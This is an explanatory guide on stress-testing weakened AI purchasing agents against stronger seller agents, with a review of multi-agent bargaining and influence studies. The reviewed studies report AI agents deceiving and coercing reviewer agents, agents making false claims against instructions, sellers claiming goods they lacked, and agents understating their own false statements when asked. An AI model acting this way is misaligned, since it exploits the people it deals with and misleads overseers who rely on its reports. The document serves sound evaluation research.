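Withholding facts from the buyer represents a partner that knows more, but knowledge is only part of what makes a partner more capable. A future seller's agent may work out the buyer's price limit from the pattern of its offers. A tester can imitate the result by telling today's seller the limit, but won't learn how often a future seller would infer it. Withholding facts also doesn't lower the buyer's benchmark score, so it can't produce an agent that scores 148.

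### Choosing a handicap

| Handicap | What stays the same | What changes besides strength | How finely testers can set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling | Developer and, usually, style | Safety training, knowledge | A few sizes |
| Earlier generation | Developer and, often, class of model | Safety training, business conduct, token counts | One step per release |
| Smaller reasoning budget | Weights, knowledge, training | Checking, search for shortcuts, perhaps caution and generosity | A few levels |
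| Less context, memory, tools or turns | Weights and training | Forgotten offers or instructions, working habits | Single turns, messages or tools |
| Lower precision or noise | Most abilities, at 4 bits | Refusals, in either direction | A few formats; noise in any amount |
| Trained imitation | Abilities outside the imitated task, if training goes well | Side effects of the extra training | One step per model imitated |
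| Withheld information | The whole model | The agent's view of this particular deal | Fact by fact |

If the maker mainly wants to know whether the agent's safety training will hold up under pressure from a more capable seller, it should weaken the agent by reducing its reasoning budget. A sibling or an older model would have different safety training, so testing one wouldn't answer that question.

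Reducing the reasoning budget is less suitable for testing whether a partner could exploit something the agent doesn't understand. Suppose next year's seller proposes a pricing formula so complex that the purchasing agent couldn't work out the cost however long it reasoned. Today's seller will probably use formulas that Claude Opus 5 understands. With less reasoning, the agent may skip the calculation, but it still has the knowledge to recognise a familiar trick at once. A smaller or older model may not understand those formulas at all, so it better represents the future agent's lack of understanding.

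Limiting an agent's memory and turns is useful for studying long negotiations, such as whether a seller can wear the buyer down over 50 messages. Withholding information from the agent is useful for studying deals with a better-informed partner, such as a supplier that has negotiated with hundreds of similar firms. Quantizing the agent makes sense when its maker plans to deploy a quantized version, since the test would then use the version to be deployed.

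### Handicaps in chess and Go

Chess players have long used handicaps to make uneven games fair. The stronger player gives odds by starting without a pawn, a knight or even a queen. Nineteenth-century masters graded amateurs by the odds they needed, so a "rook player" was someone who could compete evenly with a master who started without a rook.

In November 2025, strong human players played slow games against versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5. From these results, the project estimates that the engine would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated about 2,600 when it starts without a knight.

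However, the effect of a handicap depends on the conditions. Leela's results at rook odds corresponded to a rating of 2,321 in the slow games and 2,909 in fast games against top grandmasters. The engine moved quickly in both, so the difference came mainly from how much time the humans had. Within the slow event, its rating was higher against the stronger opponents, at 2,417. The project explains that Leela plays as if its opponent were good enough for an even match, so it accepts early draws that weaker players are glad to take.

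The effect of a handicap also depends on how strong the players are. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated in 2008 that a handicap of one knight was worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player was an international master, 600 between players rated 2,400 and 1,800, and 200 between players rated 1,100 and 900. He put it at perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces by accident. Similarly, a restriction that lowers one agent's score by 14 points may lower another's by 5 or 25, so the tester has to measure the effect on each agent.

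In Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game starts. These handicaps increase in more even steps than those in chess. According to *katago Handicap games*, a forum post by gennan based on the Go program KataGo, a two-stone handicap is worth about 20 points of territory and a nine-stone handicap about 115, or roughly 14 points for each added stone. A one-stone handicap is worth only 6 points because the weaker player just moves first without giving the opponent the usual compensation.

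This makes Go handicaps hard to add up. Nordic Go Dojo's *Table* gives an example in which A and B have an even game when B gets one stone, and B and C have an even game when C gets one stone. The two gaps total 13 points, but a two-stone handicap between A and C is worth 19.5, which would give C 6.5 points too many. Effort levels can be hard to add up for the same reason, since the step from low to medium may not equal the step from medium to high.

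The comparison with games is imperfect because odds are meant to make an uneven match fair, and a weakened-agent test does the opposite to a fairly even match. A grandmaster without a rook still understands chess just as well, so piece odds are closest to taking away an agent's tools or information. Giving a player less time on the clock is more like cutting the reasoning budget. Neither handicap reduces a grandmaster's understanding of the board to a novice's, but using a smaller model might weaken the purchasing agent's understanding in that way.

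### Strengthening the partner

The tester can also widen the gap by making the seller's agent stronger and leaving the buyer's alone. This avoids the side effects of weakening the buyer, but it can't widen the gap very much.

The easiest method is to give the seller's agent more computation, either by running it at its highest effort or by having it write several replies at each step and send the best one. In its GPT-4 study, METR combined better tools with a version of this, in which a second model chose among eight possible actions. Success rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. By comparison, OpenAI's post-training of the base model had raised it from 5% to 30%. Extra effort may not help. In trials by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, though each task ran only once and chance could explain the drop.

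Better tools might include market data or a program that estimates the buyer's limit from its offers. The tester could also let several agents work for the seller, with one studying the buyer's messages and another drafting replies. Anderson cites an Anthropic result in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents given the same number of tokens. A team may therefore help mostly because it uses more computation, which the tester can check by giving a single seller as many tokens as the whole team.

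Practice against the agent can be far more effective. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes Go programs that researchers trained to exploit KataGo's specific weaknesses, and that won more than 97% of games against it even when it was searching ahead. Leela's odds-playing versions also practise against imitations of human players, according to a commenter on *some data from leelapieceodds*. The commenter thinks, but isn't certain, that searching beyond a certain point used to make the engine play worse because it found the answers to its own best tricks. A seller's agent that expects perfect replies could similarly pass up a trick that would have worked on this buyer.

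A partner that has practised against one buyer may have become better only at dealing with that buyer, so its success doesn't correspond to any particular capability gap. The maker can use it to search for the buyer's weaknesses, but not to estimate how often an ordinary supplier will exploit them.

Testers can also check weakened-agent results by giving the stronger agent more computation or better tools, if they can measure how much these help. On the scale from the earlier example, suppose better tools raise the seller from 110 to 115. The full-strength buyer at 100 then faces a gap of 15. The tester can produce the same gap by weakening the buyer to 95 and using the ordinary seller at 110. Similar rates of exploitation in the two tests would support the assumption that only the gap matters, at least near the strength at which the maker will deploy the agent. If the strengthened seller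 exploits the buyer much more often, the weakened-agent test may understate the danger. This check works only for gaps that strengthening the seller can produce, so testing the 30-point gap would still require weakening the buyer.

### Using two handicaps at the same strength

Since every handicap has side effects, a tester should use at least two handicaps with different side effects and tune them to the same measured strength. A smaller reasoning budget pairs well with an older model. Using two older models is a poor choice because both may lack the same recent safety training and fail in the same way.

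Suppose the maker benchmarks Claude Opus 5 at low effort and gets a score of 156, which matches Claude Opus 4.7's. If no effort level had come close enough, the maker could have added a limit on turns and measured again. Both weakened agents then negotiate 400 times with the same frontier model, under the same instructions.

If the seller exploits the older model in 40% of negotiations and the low-effort agent in 22%, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is about 3 percentage points. Part of it could come from an imperfect match in the agents' strength. If the pilot showed exploitation rising by 2 percentage points for each ECI point lost, a mismatch of 3 ECI points would explain 6 of the 18 percentage points. The other 12 would mean that something besides general ability affects the result and that at least one of the weakened agents is a poor stand-in,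 which averaging the rates to 31% would hide.

The maker can look for the cause by running both agents against a scripted seller that only asks for the buyer's price limit. If the older model reveals the limit and the low-effort agent doesn't, different safety training is a likely explanation, and the lower rate is probably closer to what the agent under test will face. If neither reveals it, but the older model keeps accepting clauses it has misunderstood, the low-effort agent may be doing better only because it still has all of Opus 5's knowledge. The higher rate is then the better warning about partners whose tactics the purchasing agent won't understand. Until the maker knows which explanation is right, it should report both rates and plan for the higher one.

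## Setting up the pairings, baselines and measures

If a frontier model playing the seller gets a weakened purchasing agent to overpay in 40% of negotiations, the capability gap isn't necessarily the cause. The weakened agent might overpay just as often with a seller no more capable than itself, or with a simple script. The furniture maker therefore has to run the same negotiations with these other sellers, and with the full-strength purchasing agent.

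### The pairing grid

The table lists what the maker learns from each pairing.

| Partner | Weakened agent | Full-strength agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted neutral partner | Whether the agent can still do the job, and how often it makes costly mistakes unprompted | How often the task trips up a capable agent |
| An equal | Results with no gap, at a low absolute level | Results with no gap, at the level of deployment |
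| Frontier model | Results with the gap expected in future | Results with today's gap |

The most useful comparison is between how a weakened agent does against an equally capable agent and how it does against the frontier model. If it overpays in 15% of negotiations with its equal and 40% with the frontier model, the change of partner accounts for the 25-point difference. Working out how much of a failure rate comes from incompetence and how much from exploitation requires both these baselines and further analysis.

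A scripted partner follows fixed rules, so it treats every agent alike. When a language model plays the partner, the outcome depends partly on which model the tester picked, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out. That benchmark tests agents that bargain for a user against a scripted partner that can take advantage of them, in 1,764 paired scenarios. A fixed formula turns the agent's actions and disclosures into the final terms, so the same leak always has the same effect. The maker could use a neutral script that ignores whatever the buyer reveals, to count the buyer's own mistakes, and an exploiting script, to measure how much each leak worsens the buyer's terms.

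The simplest equal opponent is a second copy of the agent, instructed to sell instead of buy. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a 2026 study, shows why this baseline matters and why the tester should record what both sides do. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to the more capable GPT-4.1-nano 77.9% of the time, 34 percentage points more often than models did in equal pairings. But GPT-4.1-nano deferred almost as often, at 75.7%. A tester who looked only at the weaker model would have concluded that it was deferring to a superior, and missed that the deference was mutual.

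The tester should also swap the roles, so that in some runs the weakened agent sells and the frontier model buys. The purchasing agent will never sell anything, but the swap shows whether sellers have an advantage regardless of ability. In *GPTNT* (2026), pairs of models played a game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. GPT succeeded in 30.7% of games when it saw the bomb and 20.7% when it had the manual, while Gemini did slightly better with the manual.

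Speaking order also affects results. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini solved mazes together and scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first, but 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. But going last can also hurt an agent. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), one Llama agent and four GPT agents announced their moves in turn, and Llama's average payoff was 0.82 when it announced first and 0.23 when it announced last. A tester should therefore vary the opening speaker separately from the roles.

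### Tasks in which harm can be checked

The tester should choose tasks in which known facts settle whether the agent came to harm. The purchasing agent could come to harm in at least three ways:

- It exceeds its budget. The limit is $12 a box, and a program can compare it with the signed contract.
- It reveals private data. The tester gives the agent a secret, such as a rival supplier's quote of $9.40, and looks for it in the messages. A search for "9.40" would miss "we have an offer in the low nines", so a person or a model has to read the messages as well.
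- It accepts a false claim. The seller states that cardboard prices have risen 15%, the agent's own price sheet gives 3%, and the agent agrees to a surcharge based on the higher figure.

The definition of failure has to cover inaction, because an agent that refuses every offer never overpays but also never buys any boxes. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on tests of agents by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries. They counted refusing a harmless task as a failure, and separately labelled technical breakdowns that made it impossible to judge whether the agent would have acted safely. Such breakdowns can be common. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, partly because of faults in the simulated tools.

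The tester should also settle borderline cases before the first run. Annotators in the joint exercise disagreed about tasks such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. For the maker, a borderline case might be an agent that tells the seller "our budget is tight", which reveals something about the budget but not the limit.

### Measuring the user's outcome, rule-breaking and awareness

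The tester needs separate measures of how well an agent serves its user, whether it breaks rules, and whether it notices when it fails at either. Poor service and rule-breaking can each occur without the other, and the agent might not notice them.

The user's outcome is the money gained or lost, including on deals that fell through. Liang and Xu compare each negotiation with an equilibrium, the theoretical result if both sides play their best given what they know. This lets them distinguish value an agent creates, value it gives to the other side, and value it destroys by delaying or accepting a deal worse than none. In the staged negotiation, where the range is $8 to $12, the seller gets almost the whole gain at a price of $11.80. Walking away destroys $4 a box, a loss that an average of the agreed prices would leave out.

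Rule-breaking covers leaks, unauthorised commitments and anything else the user has forbidden. If the agent reveals its limit and the seller happens not to use it, the price looks fine, but another seller might take advantage. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* describes the same problem with the usual measures of agreement rate and surplus, since an agent can close every deal while violating all of its duties to the user.

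Awareness is whether the agent recognises that a partner has harmed it and reports this to the user. It matters because a user who hears about a bad contract may still be able to cancel it. To measure awareness, the tester can have the agent write its usual report after the deal, then ask it whether the seller misled it, and compare both the report and the answer with the facts. The question has to come after the report because asking earlier would put the agent on guard.

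Some studies combine measures into a single score. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a language model judge scores progress on the task and the user's negotiating position together, as 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. An agent that got everything it needed but gave away its position could score the same as one that kept its position and got nothing. A single score is convenient for ranking agents, but an agent's maker may not be able to tell from it which of the two problems to fix.

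### Getting full effort from the partner

A frontier model may not try to exploit anyone unless asked to. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), twelve models ran simulated businesses and emailed one another. More capable models did not send more misaligned emails to less capable ones, and a model's capability had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how often its emails were misaligned. A tester might conclude from such a result that the capability gap was harmless, when the stronger models hadn't used it.

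The maker should therefore run the frontier model with three sets of instructions and leave the buyer's instructions unchanged:

- Ordinary instructions are to sell the boxes for at least $8. They represent a typical supplier.
- Instructions to win are to get the highest possible price, with profit as the only score. They represent a supplier that bargains hard.
- Instructions to influence name a method, such as persuasion, deception or threats. They represent a supplier willing to cheat.

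Results under ordinary instructions are the best guide to everyday losses, while results under instructions to influence are closer to a worst case. The partner also needs a high reasoning budget and enough turns to recover from a refusal.

### The Inter-Agent Influence study

The largest experiment of this kind comes from Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*. They had one AI agent try to influence another in five environments:

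- In a privacy review, an operations agent seeks approval for a feature that breaks EU data-protection law, and a compliance agent checks it against a policy.
- In a code review, the author submits code with a security flaw or a rounding error. The reviewer can run a test that exposes it.
- In a methodology review, a report on impulsive behaviour in dogs departs from its published plan while stating that it doesn't.
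- In a scheduling task, two assistants look for a meeting time. Exactly one slot suits both of their users, and the influencing agent tries to get the slot its own user prefers, which would cost the other user a booked hour.
- In a research task, two agents share a forum, and one tries to draw the other away from its project.

In the first four environments, the influencing models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B. Each pair ran 100 times per scenario in each of four arms, which produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts. In the baseline arm of the reviews, the influencing agent presented its proposal and accepted the decision. In the other three arms, it was told either to persuade without inventing facts, to deceive, or to coerce. In the coercion arm, it also had tools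 for filing reports against the reviewer or a named employee. The research task used a slightly different set of models and tested only persuasion.

The table gives the rise in approvals over the baseline, in percentage points, across the three reviews.

| Method | All runs with the instruction | Runs with a clean attempt | Estimated effect of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
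| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 | 9.5 |

In the scheduling task, the influencing agent got its preferred slot in 3% of baseline runs, 36% of persuasion runs and 70% of deception runs. But 35% of persuasion runs ended with no meeting, so the average outcome with persuasion was no better than the baseline. In the research task, persuasion made the target 21 percentage points more likely to change direction.

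Pairs differ widely, which the averages don't show. The next table shows the effect of instructing three of the influencing models to deceive. It gives the result for the privacy review first and the code review second.

| Influencing model | Target: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Target: GPT-5.4 mini | Target: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10, +11 | +83, +14 | +85, +59 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7, +63 | +82, +37 | +61, +43 |
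| Claude Opus 4.6 | +11, +48 | +61, +28 | +79, +53 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to deceive than the other two targets in the privacy review, but it was the target that GPT-5.4 deceived most often in the code review. The maker can't assume an agent that resists false claims about delivery dates will also resist them about quality.

Smith and colleagues did not design the study to isolate the capability gap. The targets came from three developers, and none was tested at two levels of strength. In the reviews, the influencing models reasoned before answering while the targets had reasoning switched off, so the two sides differed in reasoning effort as well as in model. The pairing of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 mini comes closest to a weakened-agent test. In that pairing, deception raised approvals by 82, 37 and 29 points in the three reviews. But the study never tested GPT-5.4 against a copy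 of itself, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the target being smaller.

The study is also limited because the coercion tools gave the influencing agent more authority than a sensible organisation would allow. All the interactions were between two agents, and the researchers did not control for agents noticing they were being tested. The arms were also less distinct than their names suggest, since 57% of the persuasion transcripts in the reviews contained a false claim, even though the instructions forbade inventing facts.

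The stopping rule probably inflated the effects. A baseline run ended with the reviewer's first decision, while an influence run continued after a rejection, giving the reviewer more chances to approve. Deception had raised approvals by 5 points at the reviewer's first reply and by 31 points at the last turn. Some of that increase reflects successful persistence, which is a real danger to a purchasing agent, but the rest may come from asking the same question several times. Using the same stopping rule in every arm would avoid this ambiguity.

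### Separating the instruction from the attempt

An influencing model may refuse an instruction to deceive. In the reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 69% of the runs that called for deception and 95% of those that called for coercion, while four of the other five models almost never refused. Weak results can therefore mean either that the model can't deceive the target or that it won't try.

Comparing all runs that had the instruction with all baseline runs gives the effect of the instruction. This is the study's safest estimate, because the experimenter decides which runs get the instruction and the comparison leaves no run out. The estimate still includes the effect of the extra chances reviewers had to approve in the influence runs. For the maker, it measures what happens if a supplier tells this particular model to cheat.

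To study attempts, Smith and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to runs in which the influencing agent used the assigned method and broke no other rule. This selection can mislead because it kept just 20% of the coercion runs, and those may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to coercion. For instance, if a seller threatens only when a buyer already seems to be wavering, threats will look more effective than they are.

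A third estimate uses every run:

effect of an attempt = effect of the instruction / increase in the attempt rate

Across all deception runs in the reviews, the instruction raised approvals by 31.4 points and the share of runs containing a false claim by 75.3 points. Dividing 31.4 by 0.753 gives an estimate of 41.7 points for the effect of a deception attempt on approvals. This assumes that the instruction changes the outcome only by causing attempts, which didn't quite hold, because even deception runs without a recorded false claim had approval rates 18 points above the baseline. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 36 points.

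The maker should report the effect of the instruction, the attempt rate and the effect of an attempt. Next year's supplier may use a model that refuses less, and then the effect of an attempt will be the better guide. If today's frontier model refuses most of the time, the maker should repeat the test with another developer's model.

### How many runs

Suppose the weakened agent fails in 10% of negotiations with an equal, and the maker wants to be able to detect a rise to 20% with the frontier model. The usual targets are a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each arm is

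n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the power. With 0.10 and 0.20, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per arm. Smaller effects need many more, and detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680.

The formula assumes independent runs, but twenty negotiations over the same contract aren't fully independent, because a confusing clause will cause trouble in all of them. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario and m is the number of runs per scenario, the equivalent number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.1, 200 runs spread over 10 scenarios are equivalent to about 69 independent runs when estimating a failure rate, and 200 runs over 40 scenarios are equivalent to about 143. Using the same scenarios in both arms helps, since the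 tester can compare the arms on each scenario.

Some repetition is still necessary. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Seah and colleagues used, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed over ten attempts on about half of the 79 tasks. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five runs of each scenario is a reasonable start, and any remaining budget can go to new scenarios. The researchers analysed their results with a multilevel model, which treats tasks as groups within benchmarks so that repeated attempts aren't counted as independent evidence. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting they varied, which is another reason to use many different contracts.

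### Many comparisons

Each of the three versions of the agent is tested in five conditions: against a script, against an equally capable agent, and against a frontier model under each of three sets of instructions. At 200 runs for each of the 15 combinations, that is 3,000 negotiations before any swapping of roles. Comparing so many results risks false alarms. If there are no real differences, 12 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

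The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 12 comparisons, detecting the rise from 10% to 20% takes about 340 runs per arm instead of 200. Smith and colleagues used this correction across their many pairings. They could detect effects of 2 or 3 points by pooling results, but for one pairing in one environment they had 80% power only for effects of roughly 13 to 25 points.

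The maker can save runs by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the rate of overpaying with the frontier model versus with an equal, and giving it the most runs. The other combinations can have fewer runs, as long as the maker treats surprising results as leads to check with new runs.

### Grader error

A program can check a price, but deciding whether an agent leaked a secret or believed a lie usually requires reading the transcript. When there are thousands of transcripts, a language model will often do this. In the joint exercise, one model acting as judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, some passed an agent that started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, while the humans failed it because it had started.

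Human annotators also make mistakes. Smith and colleagues had annotators check 300 transcripts, and their yes-or-no answers matched the automatic grader's 75% of the time. When two annotators rated the same transcript, they agreed with each other only 68% of the time. When they did agree, their answer matched the grader's 84% of the time. Much of the disagreement with the grader therefore came from ambiguous questions and careless reading.

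Even random errors make an effect harder to detect. If a grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of clean runs, a true failure rate p appears as

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the grader detects 80% of true cases (s = 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (f = 0.1), true rates of 10% and 20% appear as 17% and 24%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 7, and detecting it takes about 520 runs per arm instead of 200. Improving the grader may therefore be cheaper than running more negotiations.

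Grading errors that differ between arms are worse, because more runs don't remove them. A frontier model's smooth explanation of a surcharge might convince the grader as well as the buyer, and the grader would then miss more failures in the arm that matters most. To guard against this, the tester can hide the partner's identity and instructions from the grader, give the grader the facts, and have people check a random sample from each arm.

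An agent's own account can't replace this check. When Smith and colleagues asked the influencing agents in the deception arm of the reviews whether they had knowingly said anything false, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted it in nearly every run where the grader had found a false claim, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 18% of such runs. The purchasing agent's answer about whether a seller misled it may be just as unreliable, so the maker should use it to measure awareness, not to count the harm.

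Graders also miss claims that no document covers. In the code reviews, many approvals in the deception arm involved no recorded false claim. Smith and colleagues read a random sample of 30 of these approvals and found that 24 rested at least partly on details that sounded invented about how the software would run, such as which traffic a server would let in. The documents neither confirmed nor contradicted these details, so the grader didn't count them as false. A seller could do the same with freight costs, stock levels or other customers' orders. The maker should write down the true facts on every subject a seller is likely to raise, and have the grader list separately any claim that can't be checked against those facts.

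## Bargaining experiments between weaker and stronger agents

Researchers have tested weaker bargaining agents against stronger ones, though not to forecast how today's agents will cope with future partners. Three of these experiments are similar enough to a weakened-agent test for the furniture maker to learn from them. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave some people in a market weaker agents than it gave others. *The Automated but Risky Game* compared six sizes of one model. Liang and Xu tested a strong and a weaker model in every possible pairing.

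### The same goods with different agents

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The interviews took less than ten minutes and supplied the instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking back with anyone.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees later carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

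The models were assigned at random, so Anthropic could compare Opus and Haiku without the results being skewed by keener traders choosing the better one. Many items also sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was. The table gives the overall estimates, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

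| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that an offered item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so the weaker agent cost buyers about 12% of that and sellers about 13%. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated cost of buying through Haiku, probably because the two groups of deals involved different items. A tester who lets agents choose what to trade should therefore compare prices item by item.

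Even the item-by-item estimates may mix two skills because, as Anthropic acknowledges, Opus agents may have been better at finding good deals as well as at bargaining. Assigning each buyer's agent a seller and a contract can separate these skills.

### Losses that people didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight participants were represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 placed Opus's higher and 11 placed Haiku's higher, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants saw the results of all four markets when they answered, so they had more to compare than an ordinary customer would.

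This is only moderate evidence that people can't tell. With 28 people, a test would miss a true 70–30 preference for Opus about half the time. Both ends of the fairness scale also represent unfair deals, so deals that favoured the buyer could have cancelled out deals that favoured the seller.

A test that mainly measured satisfaction would have missed the loss here, which was about an eighth when measured by price. The maker should therefore judge the contracts directly rather than wait for its staff to complain.

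The instructions participants gave their agents affected the results less than the model did. Some participants had asked for a friendly agent and others for an aggressive one. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and once Anthropic controlled for that, the remaining difference was not significant. Buyers with aggressive agents didn't pay less.

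Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, supports this. Employees in six offices each offered a book, and their agents traded the books. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The market's main weakness was that the agents knew too little about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a test of bargaining, the maker should therefore give the agent exact requirements, so that a bad deal can't result from the agent misunderstanding what the maker wanted.

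### Re-running a market from a saved state

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated second-hand market that a tester could adapt. One hundred agents, all using the same model, traded for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copied the market, switched 20 of the agents to a different model and let trading continue for another seven days. The 20 kept their goods, their histories and their place among the other 80. The researchers ran every combination of three starting markets, five tested models and three sets of instructions, for a total of 45 runs.

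The maker could put weakened agents in the 20 places and a frontier model in the other 80, then repeat the week with full-strength agents in the same 20 places. Both runs would start with the same stock and reputations.

The main results compare instructions, not capability gaps. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. GPT-5.4 had the highest share, at 55.5%, above the newer GPT-5.5. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly from goods the sellers never had.

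The platform recorded all these sales as completed because both sides had confirmed them. Wang and colleagues caught them by checking a separate record of who owned what. Similarly, a cheating supplier might offer the purchasing agent an excellent price for boxes that don't exist. A staged negotiation therefore needs a hidden stock record as well as hidden price limits.

### A ladder of model sizes

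In *The Automated but Risky Game*, agents bargained over real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer made the opening offer, and the two could exchange messages for up to 30 rounds. Buyers had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves, using 50 products randomly chosen from a set of 100.

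The study also tested six models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against one another and then against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers in the study. In both settings, larger Qwen models generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. The models are now far behind the frontier, but the design is worth copying. Testing progressively smaller agents against the same partner produces a curve, which gives the maker more information than a single weakened agent could.

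The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer when GPT-3.5 was the seller moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller when GPT-3.5 was the buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points. The next table shows the same pattern with DeepSeek-R1 on one side. It covers the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

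| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

The retail price may explain why weak buyers lost so little. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from itself, it got a discount of only 6.1%, so a weaker buyer could lose about 6 points before it was paying full price. GPT-3.5 lost half of that. Custom packaging has no published retail price, so the purchasing agent could lose considerably more. The sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage than the prices in the last column, because the wholesale cost stayed the same.

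Some buyers paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller often asked early how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, despite instructions to keep their budget private unless necessary, and then accepted an offer close to that budget. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the study, describes stronger agents as exploiting weaker ones. That description fits these cases better than those in which a seller refused to lower its price.

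### Broken budgets and sales at a loss

The weakest models also broke their users' rules most often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. GPT-3.5's rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. The other seven models exceeded their budgets in 0.4% to 4.8% of cases and sold below cost in 0.3% to 2.1%.

OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, but it exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini often walked away without a deal, which may partly explain its lower rate.

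Models exceeded their budget only when it was below the retail price, and especially when the buyer couldn't afford any price the seller should accept. The maker should include such cases in its test. For example, it could tell the seller's agent never to go below $13 a box when the buyer's limit is $12, so that the right outcome is no deal.

Buyers with a generous budget tended to accept the first price within it. Their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller in the least favourable budget setting than in the most favourable one. The weakened and full-strength agents therefore need the same price limits. Otherwise, the effect of a higher limit might look like the effect of lower ability.

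### Later evidence on bargaining skill

Newer models still differ in how quickly they concede. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), frontier models each bargained with five opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, conceded 67% of the remaining gains in each round and got 24.3% of the total. As a seller, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded 43% per round and kept 72.6%, but it closed deals in 91.7% of its negotiations, the lowest rate of any seller. Those shares count only completed deals, so they overstate how well a seller does by holding out for a high price.

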